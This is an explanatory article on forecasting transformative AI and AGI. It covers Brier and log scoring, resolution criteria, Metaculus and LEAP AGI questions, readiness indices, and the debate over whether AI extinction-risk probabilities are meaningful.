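# Handling Unanswerable and Highly Uncertain Questions in Forecasts of Transformative AI

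## What makes a question about advanced AI hard or impossible to answer

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Forecasters, AI companies and governments want to know when such systems might arrive, how much warning people will get, and how likely a catastrophe is. Ordinary research can answer some of these questions, but it can't answer many others, because there is little evidence, people don't agree on what would count as an answer, or the answer will come only after people have made the decisions that depend on it. AI forecasters borrow most of their vocabulary from weather, market and election forecasting, which people have practised for far longer.

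### Basic terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* warns that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, usually by picturing something much smaller. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, is AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Rival definitions are common. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in world GDP.

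A forecast states a degree of belief. If someone gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December and none does, that does not by itself prove them wrong. To be checkable, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding how the question turned out. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares these rules to a legal contract. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead what the country's score will be in a specific report on political freedom in a specific year.

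Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a starting frequency. For example, to predict the highest temperature in Seattle on the next 4 July, a forecaster can begin with the local record for earlier Julys and adjust for whatever is different this year (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

### How forecasters keep score

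After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The best-known rule comes from the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been tempted to "play the system" by predicting whatever would score well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, squaring the gaps and adding them up. What happened counts as 1 and everything else as 0. For a yes-or-no question with forecast *p*, this comes to

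Brier score = 2(*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better: a perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain but wrong one scores 2. A forecast of 70% scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. (Many later writers drop the 2, which gives 0.09 and 0.49.)

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better, and the best score is 0. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A Brier score cannot be worse than 2, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 when the forecaster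 is wrong.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score by reporting their real probability. Suppose someone really believes 70% and considers reporting something else:

| Reported probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
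| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 | minus infinity |

For the Brier column, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*). Lower scores are better, and the forecaster controls only the first term, so the best report is *p* = *q*. Under a cruder rule that awards the probability placed on the right answer, someone who believes 70% would expect 0.70 from claiming certainty and 0.58 from reporting 70%. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the Brier score rewards honest reporting for forecasters who are risk-neutral, so a person chasing a single first prize may still do better by exaggerating.

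It also assumes that someone will observe the outcome and score the forecast while the forecaster still cares about the score. This is often false for questions about advanced AI.

### Where forecasts break down

Vague wording is the most common problem and the easiest to fix. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Two people could expect the same world in 2040 but put the chance of transformative AI by then at 60% and 20%, because one counts a jump in scientific output as transformative and the other requires mass unemployment. Even when the definition of human-level AI stays the same, framing it differently can move survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,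 a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

Human extinction is a clearly defined event, but nobody would be left to score the forecast. In Lehmann's everyday version, a manager asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm fails, the employee isn't paid, so the employee does best by reporting zero whatever the true risk. The Brier score, where lower is better, creates the same incentive. A forecaster who believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 can receive a score only if people survive. That score is 2*p*², where *p* is the reported probability, so it is best when *p* is zero. A rule that works well for rain forecasts therefore favours false reassurance about extinction. This incentive does not show that forecasters actually shade their answers, since plenty of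 people report honestly without pay.

Counterfactual questions have a related problem. If a government halts the training of large AI systems and no disaster follows, the government cannot observe what would have happened without the halt.

Other questions will take decades to resolve. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a forecast that may not resolve until 2036. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament that asked people for the risk of human extinction by 2100, a date most participants cannot expect to live to see. Rewards that distant do little to encourage care. Dropping them does not solve the problem, because in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), concern for reputation was enough to produce strong distortions. A single outcome is also poor evidence of which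 forecaster understood AI better. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, the Brier scores of a 10% forecast and a 2% forecast will differ only slightly, at 0.02 and 0.0008.

An answer can also come too late to be useful to people who have to act. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive will probably last until it is happening, when only hasty responses are possible.

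A forecaster may also find no past case that resembles the one at hand. Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The agricultural revolution mostly came before written records. Forecasters therefore have roughly one documented transition of the right size, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. Broader categories, such as "major new technologies", include more cases, but it is much less clear that AI belongs in them.

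A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues recount how Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip makers planned around. Forecasts that AGI is near may likewise attract money and talent that bring it nearer, while a warning can make the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it strengthens its defences, which it will do only if an adviser publishes a forecast of 20% or more. Any forecast at or above 20% lowers the chance to 5%, and any forecast below 20% leaves it at 30%, so no published number would be correct, even though the adviser understands the situation perfectly.

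In the remaining case, the evidence exists but the forecaster cannot see it. A company's staff can use internal records to study how much AI tools speed up its research, but outsiders have to guess. Secrecy can also spoil a well-written question. The instructions for judging questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) treat a question as flawed if the event may well have occurred but the facts might not come out until after the resolution date. If a company built an AGI in December and announced it in March, a question about whether AGI existed by the end of the year could wrongly resolve as "no".

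A single question can have several of these problems at once. Extinction from AI by 2100 has no precedent, nobody would be left to score a forecast of it if it happened, and if it did not happen, forecasters would have to wait three-quarters of a century for a score.

### Unknown answers and missing answers

Some questions about advanced AI have an answer that nobody yet knows, or that only a few people know, while others have no determinate answer. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an observer who knows every physical fact, including everything in a developer's files. This observer could say how many chips the developer used to train its latest system, but might be unable to say whether that system is "really" AGI, because the remaining disagreement is about what should count as AGI.

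Ord compares the approach of AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud. They can see from the valley that they will later be inside it, so they pack a rope. But the haze thickens gradually as they climb, and no single step takes them into the cloud. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze, since a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that current systems should count as AGI, while he would set the bar a bit higher. He thinks the concept is still useful despite being vague, but becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, which is also when people most want to know whether it has arrived.

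Distinguishing unknown facts from vague wording matters because more research can uncover an unknown fact, but a vaguely worded question has to be rewritten. Forecasting platforms make a slightly different distinction. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is too unclear and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption of the question has failed, and it scores neither. An Ambiguous question may still have a definite answer in someone's private records.

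### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the chances, either from the structure of the case (a fair die) or from the record of many similar cases (house fires). An insurer can therefore set a premium without knowing which houses will burn. He used "uncertainty" for cases so unusual that they belong to no valid group from which to calculate a frequency. A business founder judging an untried product faces uncertainty, and so, it seems, does someone judging when transformative AI will arrive. Knight did not deny that people form estimates in such cases and act on them, but whether those estimates count as probabilities is still disputed.

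Deep uncertainty is a later term for when informed people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. It differs from one person being very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, gives 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and his 80% interval, as Ord reports it, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. That interval is wide, but he could still plan with it because it comes from a single probability distribution. Another forecaster may reject the reasoning that produced that distribution, which is a deeper difficulty. One expert projects progress from the growth of computing power, while another thinks current methods will stall until someone invents a new one. The same test results may make both more confident, so new data does not necessarily lead them to agree.

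### Who has to answer

Some people who face these questions are freer than others to decline them. Forecasting platforms have the most freedom. Metaculus's moderators choose which proposed questions to publish, and its administrators can annul a question that turns out to be flawed. Members of expert panels and surveys answer questions that someone else wrote, though they can usually skip one, which leaves a gap in the results.

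AI developers have less choice. Several have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help substantially with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer must then judge whether a particular system has reached that level, often from inconclusive tests. It cannot annul the question, because releasing the system and holding it back both assume some answer. Governments are in much the same position when they decide what to require of developers and what emergencies to prepare for, usually with less access to the evidence than the companies have.

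## Sorting and rewriting the question before forecasting it

Before estimating anything, a forecaster has to check that the question makes sense as written. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the political scientist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely how it turned out. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because it does not specify what counts as a goal or how to decide where one came from.

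### The procedure

The forecaster then has six options. The later ones generally move further from the original question, so it makes sense to stop at the first that works.

1. Forecast the question as asked. This suits a question that passes the Clairvoyance Test and has a public source for the answer. For example, Metaculus asks for the highest score that any AI system will achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Rewriting it would gain nothing.

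2. Define it more tightly. "Will AI cause mass unemployment by 2035?" could become "Will the official US unemployment rate exceed 12% in any month before 2035?" The new version is easy to check, but the 12% is arbitrary, and the word "cause" has gone because official statistics cannot show why people lost their jobs. Metaculus also advises writers to name a fallback in case the source stops publishing.

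3. Split it. Metaculus suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with separate questions about the country's GDP rank, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Splitting helps when two people mean different things by the same phrase, since they may turn out to agree on every part.

4. Make it conditional. People may disagree both about whether something will happen and about what would follow, and a conditional question isolates the second disagreement. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. Eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results at AI research.

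5. Replace it with indicators. If no single definition captures the question, the forecaster can choose several checkable events that bear on it. Nobody can look up whether society is "ready for AGI", but anyone can look up whether a country has passed a law on AI audits.

6. Set it aside and write down why. The facts may be secret, the terms may have no agreed meaning, or checking may cost too much. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones. Without a recorded reason, readers may mistake the gap for a low probability, and nobody will know when to reopen the question.

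Conditional questions are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if governments agree to halt the training of large systems, and 4% if they don't. This doesn't mean a halt would make a catastrophe more likely, because governments would probably agree to a halt only after something frightening had happened. The 10% mostly reflects how dangerous the world would already be by then. To estimate the effect of the halt itself, the forecaster has to ask about two worlds that are alike until governments decide.

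### What tight wording leaves out

A precise question can miss what people wanted to know. Suppose someone wants to know whether the United States will regulate advanced AI, and asks whether Congress will pass a particular numbered bill. If Congress drops that bill and passes a nearly identical one under another number, the question resolves as "no". Asking about "a bill such as this one" better matches what the person wants to know, but then somebody has to judge whether another bill is similar enough. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, and an arbiter had to settle it.

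Metaculus' two best-known AI questions are attempts to define AGI precisely. The first, from January 2020, is now about "weakly general AI", but an early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same thing AGI. The second, from August 2020, is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. Both Metaculus questions require a single unified system, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

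| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges actively try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
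| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

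People can still disagree about whether these criteria have been met. In the early version of the weaker question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would settle any dispute by majority vote. Metaculus' current guidelines forbid this and leave the decision to the platform's administrators.

The next table shows how the community medians have moved, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets. The 2025 figures come from two 2020 Metaculus questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised* and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki recorded the March 2026 figure, and the June figure appears beside another Metaculus question, *When will an AI program be better than humans*.

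| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | | November 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The median date for the stronger question shifted later by more than two years, then moved most of the way back within a few months. For the weaker question, the median date moved four months later over a fifteen-month period, so the expected wait fell from roughly 22 months to 11. These comparisons are possible because the criteria were fixed. If each forecaster had used their own definition of AGI, nobody could tell whether people had changed their views about AI or their definitions of AGI.

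Critics argue, with good reason, that the criteria measure the wrong thing, because a system could pass without being general or fail despite being very capable. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of a machine that played championship-level chess but lacked the general intelligence to play even checkers. A developer could similarly train one large model specifically for the SAT, the pronoun test and the video game. A very capable chatbot could fail because judges exposed it with requests its developer had trained it to refuse, or because outsiders can rarely verify how many SAT exams were in the training data. A system that could do all office work but couldn't assemble the model car would not count as the first general AI system, even if it transformed the economy.

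In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whichever system settles the stronger Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. This is very weak evidence, because only seven people had traded and the market's creator will decide the answer by personal judgement.

Toby Ord prefers to ask how long people have left to make advanced AI safe, even though the question is vague, because that is what he wants to know. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of current remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the time left for safety work. He might also spend his effort on the last 1% of jobs, which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. A forecaster can keep some of the narrow question's precision and some of the vague question's relevance by publishing the narrow forecast with the chance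 that transformative AI will have arrived by the time a system meets the narrow criteria.

### Asking how a panel will vote

The Forecasting Research Institute replaces fixed tests for AGI with a later judgement by people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does.

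The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

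People will be tempted to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which sounds like a 50% chance. But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

| By | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057 or 2058, assuming that it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. So dropping the condition moves the apparent median forward by seven or eight years. (The calculation combines medians from two separate questions, so each expert's own answers could give a somewhat different result.)

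The shortened version also turns a forecast about a vote into a forecast about AI. Panellists might recognise AGI years late or declare it too early. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP as a three-year survey, so the panel may no longer exist to vote in 2050. The Institute has already confused votes with events once, when it misread a question about the panel's future choices in the report accompanying *Introducing LEAP*, and it revised the report after readers noticed. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of panellists will later say progress was rapid is forecasting a share of 30%, but the probability they give to a majority saying so is close to zero.

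The LEAP panel's 2050 and Metaculus' 2030 are forecasts for different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts are twenty years more cautious than the public. The Metaculus question includes assembling a model car and has no cost limit, while the LEAP question leaves out physical work and covers every office profession. The forecasts also come from different people, and only the LEAP figure assumes that the event happens before 2100.

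### Building an index from indicators

Some questions, such as "Will we be ready for AGI when it arrives?", are hard to capture in a single definition. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how Metaculus tried to answer this one with its AGI 2030 Readiness Index. At The Curve, an AI conference in November 2024, participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before then. They proposed questions, criticised each other's choices and looked for ones that did not overlap. Each participant then distributed ten points among the questions, and eight scored highest.

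Two questions tied for first place. One was about legislation requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. When Metaculus published the index, it was still finalising a question about a global treaty to share the benefits of AI.

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is a weighted average of the forecasts. The size of a weight reflects how informative the question is, and its sign shows whether a "yes" is good or bad news for readiness. Hickman gives the method in words, and this formula fits the description:

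Index = 100 × Σ *w*(2*p* − 1) / Σ |*w*|

Here *p* is the probability of "yes" and *w* is the question's weight. The term 2*p* − 1 converts a probability of 0% to −1, 50% to 0 and 100% to +1.

Suppose an index contained only the top two questions, and forecasters gave the legislation a 30% chance and the incident list an 80% chance (both numbers are invented). Version A weights the questions equally. In version B, the author decides that the legislation matters twice as much as the incident list.

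| | Probability | 2*p* − 1 | Weight in A | Product in A | Weight in B | Product in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 30% | −0.4 | 3 | −1.2 | 6 | −2.4 |
| Incident list | 80% | +0.6 | 3 | +1.8 | 3 | +1.8 |
| Index | | | | 100 × 0.6 / 6 = **+10** | | 100 × (−0.6) / 9 = **−7** |

The index goes from mildly encouraging to mildly discouraging, although no forecaster has changed their mind. When the questions resolve, people will learn whether the law passed and whether the list exists, but not which weights were right. Hickman accepts this, hopes readers will disagree with the weights, and says index authors may even choose "vibes-based" weights.

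The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* method, which partly inspired the index, offers a more disciplined way to choose indicators. It rates each one by how much its answer would change a forecast on the main question. For example, an incident is a useful indicator if a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would move to 13% if it occurred and to 3% if it did not. An indicator that would leave the forecast at 5% either way deserves no weight, however easy it is to check. But the method requires defining the main question and making many conditional forecasts, which Metaculus wanted to avoid.

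A single index value also doesn't show how the forecasts are spread. With equal positive weights, two questions at 50% give an index of 0, and so does one certain "yes" with one certain "no". The index is the same whether forecasters are ignorant about both questions or certain that society has done half the work, so anyone using it should look at the separate forecasts too.

### When a question fails after people have answered it

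Even a carefully reviewed question can fail, in which case Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous or annuls it. The platform has distinguished between the two outcomes only since April 2023. Metaculus also routinely annuls conditional questions, which come in pairs. Once the condition resolves, it annuls the question that assumed the opposite outcome.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft announced that he and his colleague Greg Brockman would lead its new "advanced AI research team". On 21 November, RyanBeck (2023), in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, asked Metaculus forecasters when that team would release a model or feature. The two men returned to OpenAI within days, and Metaculus annulled the question on 29 November. The events were public knowledge, but the question could not be resolved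 because it assumed a team that never got going.

Annulment can discard a lot of work. Metaculus annulled *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about ordering through major AI interfaces before 2026, after 20 days. By then, about 1,300 people had forecast on it, and the community estimate was 75%. Metaculus also annulled its question about when an AI program would forecast better than humans on the platform, for which the median forecast was August 2032. By contrast, on a narrower question about the same subject, forecasters put a 98% chance on an AI system beating human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030.

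Some questions can only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. For example, a leak could prove that a company secretly built an AGI before 2027, but nothing could prove that no company did. If the platform annuls the question when no leak appears, it scores forecasters only when the answer is "yes", so their best forecast is 100% whatever they believe. To avoid this, the question writer has to define in advance what will count as a "no", for example that no named newspaper has reported such a system by a certain date. The question is then about reports of a secret AGI, and its title should make that clear.

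Platforms also differ in who decides unclear cases. For especially important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more judges named in advance in the question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides at the betting site Kalshi, while at Polymarket, another betting site, holders of a cryptocurrency vote and those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. This gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which will usually be the correct one if the facts are plain. Whether a system is "really" AGI is not a plain fact, so a forecaster on such a question would also have to predict how people will vote.

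## Deciding whether to give a number at all

A forecaster may have almost nothing to base a probability on, even when a question has clear wording and fair resolution criteria. For example, some people answer "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" with a figure such as 3%, while others think any figure would be misleading. The dispute matters most to governments, because a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for any government, while a risk of one in a million might not justify a new law.

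### The case against a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for refusing to give a number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction from AI, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, the companies and users who lose out can fairly ask where the risk estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can answer by citing past cases, citing a theory, or asking people to trust their judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, and they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability.

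Past cases work well for estimating risk in car insurance, where choosing a different reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison) might change the estimate by about 20%. They work less well in politics, where in 2015 forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or to lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

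Even a long record of past events may not support an estimate for an event far more extreme than any in it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a trend that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, but the extrapolation covers seven more, and a slight bend in the trend line could make the estimate 1,000 times smaller.

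Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests then help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Several models assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of impacts, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

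This leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. In the participants' written reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor found the kind of speculation anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

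A survey that titotal describes is more damaging, because the disagreement came from the form of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. These were members of the public, and experts may be harder to sway, but at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

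### Whether anyone could catch a forecaster who overstates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to make an unexplained estimate convincing. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections, they say, would not convince anyone that aliens will land within a year. They also claim that people can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, and they support this with a calculation.

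Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster must answer about a hundred million (10⁸) questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

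They let ε stand for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below the floor. On those questions F's expected advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all questions it is of order ε² and ε³. Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per question, so an average over *N* questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). To detect the advantage, *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁴ under the log score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With the constants included, that is roughly 9 × 10⁸ and 1.2 × 10¹² questions.

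The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise then comes from one of them happening to get easier questions or luckier outcomes. An organiser who wanted to compare them would give both the same questions. Their forecasts are identical on 99% of these, so they get the same scores on those questions whatever the outcomes.

Here is the paired calculation for the log score. On a question with true probability *p* below ε, F's lead over G is ln(*p*/ε) if the event happens, which is negative, and approximately ε − *p* if it doesn't. F's expected lead on that question is therefore

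*p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*.

Integrating over *p* from 0 to ε gives an average lead of ε²/4 per question, counting the questions where the lead is zero. Nearly all the variance comes from the rare events that do happen, and it also works out at ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation, so

*N* = 1.645² × variance ÷ (average lead)² = 2.71 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

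The same steps for the Brier score give 2.71 × 3/ε².

| | F's average lead | Variance of the lead | Same questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | about 108,000 | about 10⁸ |
| Brier score | 2ε³/3 | 4ε⁴/3 | about 81,000 | about 10¹² |

Pairing the forecasters cuts the requirement a thousandfold under the log score and more than ten-millionfold under the Brier score. (The formula treats the total lead as normally distributed, which is rough when only a few events decide the result. An exact count for the log score puts F ahead about 93% of the time after 108,000 questions, and reaching 95% takes about 140,000.)

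Most of those 108,000 questions are also unnecessary, because F and G agree on them. An organiser could keep only the 1,080 or so on which G says 1% and F says less. About five of those events will happen if F is right, and about eleven if G is right. A tournament with that many rare-event questions would be a lot of work, but it is possible.

So the claim that nobody could detect the exaggeration is wrong, though parts of the argument are right. Smaller risks are harder to test. If someone gives each of 300 events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that is good evidence that the estimates were too high, because correct estimates would produce this result only 5% of the time. Equally strong evidence against estimates of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. The events also have to be independent, and a thousand questions about the same war would not be.

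The larger problem is that those questions would be about events like freak storms, sudden bankruptcies and fringe candidates, and skill at judging these may not carry over to judging the risk of extinction from AI. This is the reference class problem again, and pairing the forecasters does not help solve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, since the log score's penalty for a wrong forecast of 0% is unlimited. They say that someone unsure of the right figure will rationally choose the higher end of their range. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say the best report is the mean of the range, which can be well above the median. If a forecaster's belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.4%. Reporting 1.4% isn't an exaggeration, because if the forecaster's spread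 is reasonable, events of this sort will happen about 1.4% of the time.

### Replies from people who want numbers

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but ones that are harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably raise the risk of extinction. Both positions depend on estimates of how small a risk must be to count as negligible and how much restrictions would raise the risk of extinction.

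A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a political principle that evidence about AI can't settle. Someone who thinks that wrongly allowing a dangerous technology is as bad as wrongly banning a safe one has no reason to accept it.

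Hickman's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The community forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some writers published articles saying that an invasion was unlikely or would not happen. The numbers let readers see opinion shifting, which is hard to see from articles. But countries invade each other often enough for forecasters to have practised on similar questions, so the example supports giving numbers for unusual events more than for unprecedented ones.

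Giving numbers can also expose mistakes that phrases like "very unlikely" and "more worried" would hide. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total.

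Others argue that anyone who has to act is using a probability, whether they admit it or not. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would halve the chance of an AI accident costing $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the accident without the safeguard, the safeguard saves *p* × $500 billion on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 1%. A minister who turns it down is acting as if the chance is below 1%, even if they refuse to give a number.

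The minister can't avoid taking a position, but supporters of this argument tend to overstate what it proves. At most, the decision shows whether the minister thinks the risk is above or below 1%. It may not show even that, because the minister might think the risk is 5% and still believe that a government shouldn't spend public money on a danger it can't demonstrate.

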